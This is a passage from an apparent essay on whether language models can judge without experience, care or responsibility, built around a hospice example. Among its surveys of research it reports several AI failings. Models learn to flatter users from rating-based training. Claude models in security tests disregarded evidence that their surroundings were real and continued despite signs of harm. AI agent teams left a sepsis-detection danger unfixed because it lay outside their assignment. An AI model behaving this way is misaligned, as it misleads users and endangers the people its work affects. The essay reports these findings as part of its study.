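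In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the team found 171 vectors and that these influenced the model's behavior. It also found that steering works in much smaller models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that these representations are consistent across languages. In Singh and Chopra's models, the arrangement of emotions resembled the one psychologists find in people, which is based on how pleasant and how intense the emotions are.

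*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that decoding an emotion from a network's activity proves only that the information is there. Steering is therefore an essential part of this evidence. If adding the emotion's vector to the network's activity changes the output, the state has effects as well as causes, which is what functionalists look for in a mental state.

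But a state can play a role in behaviour without being the emotion it represents. When the nurse sees that the daughter is frightened, her brain represents that fear, and the representation changes what she says next, although she may be calm herself. A vector that becomes active when a model reads the daughter's message could represent the daughter's fear in the same way. If the nurse were afraid herself, her heart would also race and she would want to leave the room. A model has no heart, and steering experiments don't show whether anything in it minds being in the state they induce.

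An accurate representation of the daughter's fear may be enough to give advice. A nurse who felt every family's fear would soon be unable to help any of them. The vectors therefore support the claim that models can take feelings into account, but don't settle whether models have feelings.

### What Mary learns

Even someone who had read everything about a sensation might lack some knowledge of it. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued for this in 1982 with the story of Mary, the scientist in the black and white room. His knowledge argument has two premises and a conclusion:

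1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing colour.
2. When she first sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. Therefore, some facts about seeing colour are not physical facts.

Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical, but he later gave up his conclusion. The second premise matters most for a language model. A model's information is worse than Mary's because it comes only from what people have written, which omits many facts and contains many errors.

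Dennett rejected the second premise. He thought that we fail to imagine how much Mary would know, and that she would recognise red at once. David Lewis accepted that she gains something but argued that it is the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red, not a new fact. Other physicalists say that she comes to know an old fact in a new way.

Real people with ordinary knowledge seem to gain something from a new sense. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children aged 8 to 17 who gained useful sight through treatment. They could tell objects apart by looking, but at first they could not match what they saw with objects they knew by touch.

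What Mary gains may not improve her decisions. Suppose she has to choose a colour for the hospice walls while still in the room, using records of which colours patients find restful. When she comes out and sees the paint, she learns what the patients see, but if her records were complete, she has no reason to change her choice.

Lewis's reply suggests how experience could help someone whose records are incomplete. A nurse who can imagine an afternoon of nausea can estimate from that how bad a month of it would be. This helps someone who, unlike a model, can't draw on thousands of patients' accounts.

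### Choosing what nobody can try in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that experience is harder to replace when people choose for themselves. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that teach a person something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child, and her best-known hypothetical is becoming a vampire.

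In standard decision theory, a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results for each option:

expected value of an option = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome)

Paul argues that people can't assign values to outcomes if they don't know what those outcomes would be like for them. Asking others does not fully solve the problem. Every vampire may say they are delighted, but they are judging by a vampire's preferences, and the person deciding whether to become one still has human preferences. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

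Her critics reply that testimony gives people a good enough estimate for many such choices. Someone who has never had an operation can sensibly rely on what earlier patients say about it. This reply is convincing when most patients agree and their values haven't changed greatly, but less so when their reports vary widely, as reports of a last illness probably do.

The father in the hospice knows better than anyone what the treatment feels like, but he may not know what his days would be like without it, and nobody advising him has experienced dying. Neither the nurse's experience of seasickness nor the model's reading supplies that missing knowledge. If the doctors think it safe, a short break from the treatment could supply some of it, because he would find out what a week without nausea is worth to him while he could still change his mind. Paul's argument therefore supports the model's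 advice. It also puts the nurse at nearly the same disadvantage as the model, because the experience that matters most is the father's.

### What the nurse's seasickness adds

The nurse's memory of being sick can still improve her judgment. It may prompt her to ask about nausea when nobody has mentioned it, and keep her from treating "some sickness" as a minor side effect. It can also mislead her, because sickness on a rough ferry crossing ends in a few hours and she knew it would. In each case, her memory is evidence about the father, and other evidence can replace it. If he says he dreads every meal, a model can give that as much weight as she does.

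Some of what she knows may make no difference to her advice. As she sits with him, her idea of what he is going through is part of her life and perhaps a comfort to him. But if someone without that idea would have given the same advice, the idea has not improved it.

Researchers could measure how often firsthand experience makes a difference. They could give nurses and models two versions of the notes on real patients, one naming every symptom and the other recording only signs such as an untouched lunch, a bowl beside the bed and a request to keep the door shut at mealtimes. They could then ask both groups to estimate how bad each patient's days were, and compare the estimates with what the patient said. If models did worse than nurses only on the second version, having been sick might be helping the nurses recognize the symptoms, although years on the ward could also explain the difference.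 Comparing nurses who had been through serious illness with equally experienced nurses who had not would help to separate the two explanations.

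## How well language models judge

Whether the nurse's seasickness gives her an advantage depends partly on how well a model judges without it. Researchers have tested models on moral dilemmas, emotional situations, medical cases and research decisions, often comparing them with experts. They have also tested whether models can predict people's choices, including mistakes that a good adviser would avoid.

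### Predicting people's choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues set out to predict people's choices in any psychology experiment that can be put into words. They turned 160 experiments into text, covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In one experiment, participants decided which trees to plant in two gardens. The text describes each tree and records which key the participant pressed and how many points the choice earned. Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to predict the key presses, and called the result Centaur.

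They scored each model by averaging this quantity over all the choices:

−ln p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the choice a participant made. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives two options equal chances scores 0.69. Psychologists designed each of the specialised models in the table for a single kind of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialised model |
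|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 0.64 for the choice the person actually made, and a score of 0.56 to about 0.57. The improvement is modest for any one choice, but Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

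The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur stopped resembling a person when they changed the experiments. According to Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a copy of a *Science* news story, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and could produce reaction times of one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers's group adds that even successful prediction would not explain how people think. That objection matters more to psychologists than to people who only want forecasts, but the digit recall result shows that Centaur's forecasts can also be wrong.

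Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to always choose J. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted participants' choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding suspect that it was using patterns in the earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. But its predictions got worse, so it had been using some information in the original instructions.

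In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and found that such patterns are only part of the explanation. When the researchers hid what participants had seen and what each choice had earned, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance. On familiar kinds of experiment, models about a hundredth the size of Centaur could match it. On new kinds, larger models did clearly better, and Oh and Gobet regard the models' predictions for those experiments as unproven.

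Good predictions also provide little evidence of how the predictor works. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that, on one well-known task, other language models came close to Centaur's performance when given only information about the task's structure.

### Predicting one person

Prediction could still be useful in a hospice. If the father became too ill to speak, his doctors would ask the family what he would have wanted, and a model with detailed information about him might help them answer.

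Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested something similar. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 tries to answer as each person would. The table shows how often different methods matched people's answers to a long-running survey of American attitudes:

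| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts alone barely improved predictions over assuming that everyone is typical. The interview helped a great deal, sometimes because the person had more or less given the answer and sometimes because the model could infer it. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

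The interviews did not help with the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. The simulated players stayed too close to whatever would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how far people act on them when something is at stake. Likewise, what the father once told an interviewer about fighting to the end may be a poor guide to what he would choose after a month of nausea.

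Training on records of people's behaviour can improve such predictions. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and the results of experiments. Across 29 areas of behaviour, its predictions about individuals were correct 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models. These figures are from November 2026, so they reflect the performance of current general-purpose models.

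Language models may predict people poorly partly because they are trained to be helpful. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that training a text predictor to be an assistant makes its behaviour less like people's, and that the effect is larger in newer models. Earlier models shared many human biases, while later ones tend to respond more rationally. Developers may therefore be making models better at giving advice while making them worse at imitating people, and a low score for predicting people is not evidence of poor judgment.

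### Advice that readers prefer

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares advice from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

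Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, identify two weaknesses in this study. Raters without expertise might miss subtle flaws, and some of the columns might have been in GPT-4o's training data. Their own comparison used the older GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas published after its release. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to make its style resemble his. They recruited academics and clergy as well as business students and members of the public, none of whom knew who had written which advice.

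When raters judged one piece of advice at a time, the two sources scored about equally well. When they had to choose between them, the public preferred GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the business students 51.3%. Only the public's preference was clearly above chance. Only 11 experts made these choices, so their result is compatible with a substantial preference for either source. Their result still makes it unlikely that GPT-4's advice contained blunders any trained reader would spot.

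The quality of the writing could account for some of these preferences. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this argument about an earlier study, in which raters compared GPT-4 with undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues controlled for style better by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but their raters still judged the advice by reading it, and nobody followed it and reported back. A daughter could find advice about her father wise when she reads it, then discover after following it that it overlooked what he minded most.

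### Emotional and medical cases

Tests with an answer key depend less on readers' preferences. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to GPT-4, o1, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 in the winter of 2024–25. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker picks the emotion Alfonso is most likely to feel. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, while the people on whom the designers first tried the tests, many of them students, averaged 56%.

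Question lists for three of the tests are available online, so they may have been in the models' training data. But the models also scored 86% on a test whose questions are under copyright and harder to find. Test takers read about situations, such as a boss complaining about neglected work just after a big success, and say what they would think. They get credit for accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied, but not for deciding that this one is always unfair.

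The models chose the calming thought, though as far as anyone knows they had no irritation to calm. A person might also choose it and still be angry all evening. So the test measures whether someone knows how to handle an emotion, which is mainly what an adviser needs to know. The models did worst, at 75%, on a test about dealing with other people's emotions at work. Each of five approaches, including compromise and avoidance, is correct in four of that test's 20 cases, so always choosing the kind response would not earn a high score. All six models are now old, and their successors probably do better.

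Medical decisions are closer to the daughter's question. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) asked 92 practising doctors how they would manage the patients in five written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, and GPT-4 by itself did about as well as the doctors who used it. However, the cases were already written up, whereas on a ward somebody has to examine the patient, decide which complaints to record and notice what he leaves out.

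### Choosing what to try next

Scientists also use judgment when they decide which experiment to run, since no rule tells them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, carried them out. This arrangement kept skill at programming from passing for skill at choosing. They defined taste by how much experimental computing a researcher needs to reach a given score:

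taste = computing the expert used ÷ computing the model used

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt as the standard. A model that matches that attempt's score with half the computing has a taste of 2. They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, and kept the problems private to keep them out of the models' training data.

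Choosing between research proposals takes a similar kind of judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers produced the answer key, discussing their disagreements before settling their scores. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the key 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. More reasoning helped, since the same model scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

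A model gets less evidence in TASTE than in TasteVal, where each experiment gives it new evidence and lets it recover from a poor choice. In TASTE, the model compares two proposals once, and its choice is scored against the preferences of a particular group of researchers. Some of those preferences may come from years of watching projects fail, and researchers publish far less about failures than about successes. The models may lack good judgment, or they may only fail to share this group's opinions, and nobody can tell which until someone carries out the proposals.

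The daughter's question has something in common with both tests. A short break from the treatment is an experiment, and a model that is good at choosing experiments may well be good at suggesting such a break. How much the extra weeks are worth depends on her father's preferences.

### When the answer changes for no good reason

Kilov and colleagues broke moral judgment into its parts and compared six leading models of 2025 with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally reasoned better than the ordinary people on standard moral cases. But when the researchers wrote new cases that buried the morally important features among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than ordinary people. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the high ratings, because people who write to an advice column have already picked out the moral problem.

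Wording can change a verdict too. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study of GPT-4o and other models of its generation. In difficult moral cases, people often prefer doing nothing to taking action, and the models showed this bias more strongly. Unlike people, the models also leaned toward either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Suppose the daughter asks whether her father should stop the treatment, and her brother asks whether their father should continue it. A model that leans toward "no" will give them opposite advice. Maier, one of the researchers, warned that models are "good at giving answers that superficially appear compelling".

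More recent models still have a related fault, which is that the order of the options can change their choice. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists the results of a test that presents the same options in both orders. Even the most consistent of 27 models in April 2026 reversed its choice 19.8% of the time. Reversals are more excusable when the options are nearly equal, but a judge who can't decide should call a tie rather than confidently prefer whichever option came first or last.

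A model can also be sycophantic, leaning toward what the user already thinks. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* draws on more than 100,000 comparisons in which people talked to two unnamed models and picked the better one. By June 2026 it covered 51 models. The raters rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, yet Prolific concludes that a model trained on their combined ratings would still learn to flatter. Training to maximize ratings can reinforce behavior that earns a small reward as well as behavior that earns a large one. If the daughter writes that her father has always been a fighter, the model may give her more encouragement to continue than the facts support.

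Models that act on their own can make a more dangerous mistake. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models in security tests had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. The models gave too much weight to their instructions, which described a simulation. By contrast, a nurse who had been told that the patient in a training exercise was a dummy would stop if it began to bleed.

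### Testing for competence

These faults are the reason to distinguish moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them for the right reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise the same objection as Kilov's larger group, that existing tests look mainly at verdicts. A model can reach the usual verdict for a bad reason, and this will show only when the case changes.

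*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Haas, Bridgers and Manzini of Google DeepMind with other researchers, including May, proposes a set of tests to find out. Adversarial tests would try to expose an imitation, and confirmatory tests would look for positive signs of competence. In the father's case, an adversarial test might give him a different name, reverse the question or add a paragraph about the hospice car park, and competent advice should stay the same. A confirmatory test might move the wedding from June to next week, or have him say that he no longer enjoys visits, and check whether the advice changes in the right direction and because of the new fact.

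Haas and colleagues point out that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of which aren't moral, so it can be hard to say what ought to make a difference. The cost of a treatment, for example, might matter to one family and not to another. They also note that people in different cultures disagree about what is right, so a model with users all over the world can't be judged against a single set of correct answers. Consistency is therefore easier to test than correctness, but a model could pass every consistency test and still give too much weight to a few more weeks of life.

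The tests would still have practical value. According to UAB Reporter, the researchers give the example of a model that helps allocate organs for transplant. They argue that proof of competence would be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, on cases nobody thought to test. The daughter can run a rough version of the tests herself by asking the question both ways and leaving out her own opinion.

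### Whether a missing body explains the failures

If good judgment required a living body, models should fail most at tasks where bodies and feelings matter most, and should keep failing at them while improving at others. The results don't follow this pattern closely. Models did very well on written tests about emotion but poorly at ranking research proposals, a task that doesn't concern anyone's body. Some of their errors, such as a preference for the word "no" or for one position in a list, have no obvious connection with hunger, pain or fear.

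Most of these faults look like ordinary products of training. For example, developers reward models for pleasing raters, so the models learn to agree with people. If so, better training would fix the faults, and developers can measure whether it does. In the spring of 2026, models still commonly reversed their judgments when the order of the options changed.

The failures better fit the prediction that models struggle where people rarely write down the relevant knowledge. Researchers seldom publish their reasons for doubting a colleague's proposal, and people's descriptions of themselves leave out much of how they behave when money is at stake. Chiron's success suggests that records of what people did can fill some of these gaps, but they may not fill all of them. Park and colleagues also trained a model on other participants' choices in the economic games, and it gave nearly everyone the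 same answer.

Two findings offer enactivists more support. In the security tests, the models continued with a task despite signs that they could do real harm, as one might expect from a system if nothing mattered to it. But people trained to trust their instructions can make the same mistake, and a model could learn to check its surroundings without caring about them. Several models also missed morally important details that ordinary people noticed. Dreyfus and Varela would have predicted this kind of failure, because they thought that people learn what to notice by acting, making mistakes and feeling bad about them.

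That experiment used models from 2025, and researchers could repeat it with current ones. They could hide in the cases some details that people often write about, such as a patient saying he is a burden, and others that nurses notice but seldom record, such as a man starting to give his things away. If the models detected only the first kind, the most likely explanation would be a gap in their training data. If they missed both kinds, while nurses who had read far less caught them, enactivists would have much stronger evidence that training on text cannot replace experience. If the models detected both, they would have learned to detect what matters without ever having had a body.

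## Care, stakes and responsibility

Suppose a future model passes every such test. It notices the man who has started giving his things away, and its advice holds up across thousands of cases. It still has nothing to lose if the advice turns out badly, and nobody can hold it responsible for what it wrote. Some philosophers conclude that it has not judged at all. Others think it has, but that we also want the people who advise us to have something at stake and to be responsible for their advice.

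The two views are easy to confuse because we can want people who do a task to have a quality the task doesn't require. We want cashiers to be honest, but a cashier who counts the till correctly and then steals ten dollars from it has still counted correctly. If judging requires caring no more than counting requires honesty, a model that doesn't care can judge, and the daughter may still have good reasons to prefer the nurse.

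### Giving a damn

John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Topos Institute, 2025). He meant this partly to explain why computers could not understand stories. *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on his essay, retells one of his examples. A dog frightened a woman's pet rat, which ran up her trouser leg, and she sheepishly let down her jeans in public to free it. German has different words for the simple, stupid and bashful senses of "sheepish". Haugeland argued that a translator must appreciate her embarrassment to choose the right one, and that this requires a sense of self that can be embarrassed too.

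Current language models easily choose the word for bashful. The example failed as a prediction about machines, as did Bender and Koller's catapult example, but it may still correctly describe how people understand the story.

Haugeland's later argument depends less on prediction. In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he said that someone who didn't care whether theory and observation agreed could not be a scientist. He called this kind of caring "ordinary responsibility". A deeper kind of responsibility requires people to face the possibility that they must give up their whole approach. The hospice nurse might show ordinary responsibility by being bothered when the father is still sick on the day she expected him to improve, and finding out why. She might show the deeper kind by admitting after twenty years that her ward treats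 too many people for too long.

Models now check their own results and discard some of them, which from outside looks like ordinary responsibility. Haugeland would probably have said that a model doing this is just following one more instruction. He thought people can refuse a rule they are given, whereas a computer can't refuse its highest-priority program. He considered the objection that a person's conscience might also be a high-priority rule, but calling the idea "absurd, and even vile", as he did, doesn't answer it.

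*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies Haugeland's ideas to language models and argues that nothing can understand without care and the capacity to take responsibility. It contrasts additive approaches to understanding, which treat care as an extra ability that a system could lose and still reason as before, with transformative approaches, on which care changes what the reasoning is. The comparison with the cashier assumes an additive approach, so a follower of Haugeland would reject it. They would then have to explain how a model's reasoning differs from a person's when both give the same considerations the same weight and reach the same advice.

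### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, who taught philosophy and computer science at the University of Toronto, made care part of the definition of judgment in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment*. He called what computers do reckoning. A reckoning system handles representations that we can interpret, but it doesn't understand what they are about. He defined judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

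Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes an example from Smith's book, in which a computer is about to copy a file to a USB stick. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file anyway, because it can't distinguish a particular stick from whatever is in the drive. Smith thought that a system capable of judgment must know there is a difference between a thing and a description of it, and must go by the thing rather than the description when the two conflict.

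A nurse could make the computer's mistake too, if someone swapped two patients' charts. Smith's point is that she would be horrified to find out, because her duty was to the man in the bed and not to "the patient on this chart". Language models can also notice when a chart doesn't fit a patient. But the Claude models that trusted their instructions over the evidence in security tests showed much the same failure to defer to the world that Smith described.

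Smith's definition still assumes too much. If judgment includes ethical commitment, a system without commitment can't judge, however good its advice is. Smith also wanted the word to keep its ordinary sense, in which people "lack judgment" if they don't think through the consequences of what they do. We usually learn whether they have done so from how they act. Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a 2021 review, adds that no existing algorithm would balk at a request or express moral outrage. Language models now do both, so a critic has to identify something missing other than the behaviour. Smith allowed that a different kind of machine might one day judge, and did not think being artificial was the obstacle.

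### The disinterested judge

Smith's word "dispassionate" raises a difficulty for the view that judges need something at stake. Courts try to exclude judges who have a stake in the case. A judge who owns shares in a company can't hear a case against it, and an old legal maxim forbids anyone to judge their own cause. This practice suggests that having more to lose doesn't make people judge better.

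Stakes can also distort advice in a hospice. The daughter dreads losing her father, and a nurse may be under pressure from a manager who needs the bed. The model has no stake in either the bed or more time with him. But its developer has a financial interest, because returning customers bring in more revenue and flattery is one way to keep them.

A defender of care can reply that a judge should have no stake in who wins but should care a great deal about getting the decision right. A judge who tossed a coin would have no bias, but we would not want her deciding cases. This reply seems correct, but it weakens the enactive case. Enactivists trace all concern to a living thing's precariousness, and a good judge has to keep her own interests out of the decision. As with Varela's ethics, they can say that only a creature with interests can learn to set them aside, but that would explain only how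 people become impartial.

Courts also have procedures that work whether or not a judge cares about the case. They require her to publish reasons, and they let the losing side appeal, although in many countries the loser can't sue her over the decision, however much harm it did. People could apply some of these procedures to a machine.

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, describes a drawback of impartiality in *Machines of Caring Grace*, an essay reprinted by More Dark Than Shark. He compares AI to a bureaucracy whose clerk understands your concern but has to follow the rules. People design such systems to keep personal judgment out, even from decisions that shape someone's life. The comparison fits older software better than language models, which can respond to details that no rule mentions. But it fits the institutions that use language models very well, because a clerk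 who once blamed the rules can now blame the model.

### Acting for the right reasons

A judge who cares about getting it right acts for the right reasons. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, writing in 2015 about weapons that select their own targets, argued that a machine can't. In one of their examples, a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members enlists when his country fights a just war against an army drawn mostly from that group. He kills enemy soldiers while obeying every law of war. He acts as a decent soldier would, yet most people would rather send the decent soldier. Purves and his colleagues think an autonomous weapon resembles a soldier who feels nothing about killing, because it has neither good nor bad reasons for what it does.

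They also argued that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules, so a machine following such a list would make mistakes. That objection has little force against language models, which learn from examples. Their point about reasons would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

Suppose the nurse wants to free a bed on the ward, so she tells the daughter that her father should stop the treatment, and stopping happens to be best for him. If the daughter found out, she could complain that the nurse is unreliable, since the nurse might have said the opposite in a quiet week. Consistency tests could detect this kind of unreliability in a model. The daughter could also complain that the nurse put something else ahead of her father. This complaint is harder to apply to the model, which as far as anyone knows has no interests of its own to put ahead of his. The model may not act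 for his sake, but that would be a lack of goodwill rather than a betrayal.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2021 that goodwill requires feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experience. Véliz calls algorithms a kind of moral zombie, because they can do what moral agents do without feeling anything. She argues as follows:

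1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is.
2. A being that feels nothing lacks this knowledge and can't value anything.
3. A being that can't value anything can't act for moral reasons.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, so they can't act for moral reasons or be morally responsible.

The people born unable to feel pain are a problem for the opening premise, because nobody would excuse one of them for breaking a stranger's arm. Véliz can weaken the premise to say that a moral agent must have felt something bad, such as grief or fear. This version is more plausible, and it makes feeling a condition of responsibility. It is less clear that weighing considerations requires feeling. Véliz says that an algorithm's values are at most items on a list, with numbers for their importance. A language model has no such list, and how much importance its advice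 gives the wedding can depend on how ill the father is. Whether anything is valuable to the model is a separate question, which the evidence from emotion vectors didn't settle.

### Speaking as a commitment

Winograd reached his view of care through language. He wrote SHRDLU, a famous early program that took instructions in English, and later became a critic of such programs. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile, published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which brought Maturana's ideas into computing. They drew on speech act theory, the idea that people do things by speaking. When the nurse says, "I'll be back on Thursday," she makes a promise, and the daughter can complain if she doesn't come. Winograd and Flores thought that even a true statement depends on the speaker's ability to commit. If the nurse says that the sickness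 should ease within days of stopping the drug, she has to be ready to defend this or take it back.

Winograd and Flores wrote that "a computer can never enter into a commitment," in a passage reproduced in Rutgers University's *Creativity And Commitment*, though they allowed that it can convey its designers' commitments. Their other examples are out of date. They describe a 1960s chatbot script called DOCTOR, which would answer someone who reported swallowing poison by asking how long they had been doing it. They blamed the fixed patterns that programmers gave such systems, and thought that adjusting numerical weights would not overcome the problem. Language models learn by adjusting weights, and they tell someone who reports swallowing poison to call for help.

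The point about commitment has held up better. A column in Communications of the ACM applies it to language models, arguing that predicting the words of a promise is very different from making one. When someone breaks a promise, the people involved have to talk further to repair the relationship. A model with a calendar could send the daughter a message on Thursday and apologise if the message was late. But they would have no relationship to repair in the column's sense, because the model would lose nothing if she stopped trusting it.

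Advice can be useful even when no one takes responsibility for it. Hikers turn back when an unsigned note on the trail warns them that the bridge is out. Commitment matters more when the listener can't check the advice, because the nurse's willingness to answer for what she says is a sign that she took care over it. A long record of good advice, which a model could have, can replace commitment as a sign of quality, but it doesn't give the daughter a person she can go back to about the advice.

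### Morality without a mind

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a system can be a moral agent without being morally responsible. In their account, whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At a suitable level, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, even if it has no feelings, intentions or free will. Floridi and Sanders called this mindless morality.

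Floridi and Sanders' best example is a search-and-rescue dog. The dog saves lives, so it is a source of moral good, but the search is a game to the dog, and nobody thinks it is responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders would call it accountable, meaning that we can identify it as the source of an action and respond, for example by retraining a dog or by repairing, disconnecting or deleting a program.

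This definition of a moral agent is helpful for talking about harm that no person intended. It gives little support to the claim that models judge, because the standard is easy to meet. A pump that adjusts its own dosing rules could qualify without weighing any reasons. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to show how people and computers differ. It also discusses whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for what it did.

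### Who answers for the advice

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know how it would behave and had some control over it. The maker of an ordinary pump meets this condition, but the maker of a machine that keeps learning may not, because its behaviour comes from experience that nobody programmed. The user doesn't meet it either. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept harms for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.

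The usual reply is that firms and users can answer for what a machine does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes looking back to find who was at fault from looking forward to decide who has which duties. There need not be a gap in forward-looking responsibility, because a developer can accept a duty to test its model, watch for harm and withdraw the model if necessary. When looking back, the law often makes people pay for harm they did not foresee. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's. We can also blame a firm for choosing to release a model whose behavior it couldn't predict.

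The reply works better for compensation and prevention than for explanation and apology. If the model's advice goes badly, the daughter can ask the company why the model told her to press for a break in the treatment. An employee who never considered her father's case may express sincere regret, but the company may be unable to reconstruct how the model produced the advice. The nurse can tell the daughter what she saw and why she thought it mattered.

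Having a person approve each answer does not automatically fill this gap. A doctor who reads the model's advice, compares it with the patient and sometimes overrules it can answer for the result. With only twenty seconds for each case, a doctor has little chance to do this, so the approval mainly determines who is named if a patient complains.

### Responsibility in a team of machines

Responsibility can also be lost among AI agents working as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating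 27 of them would cost $108,000, already over the $100,000 total allowed. The agents could not meet both requirements, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. Another model read the transcripts and found that teams were less likely to test the complete system, discover that it was missing sick patients, and try to fix it. Agents noticed a danger and left it alone because it was outside their assignment, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility when people do it.

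The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team across all the models, and how much of the improvement remained once the researchers allowed for testing, discovering and fixing:

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
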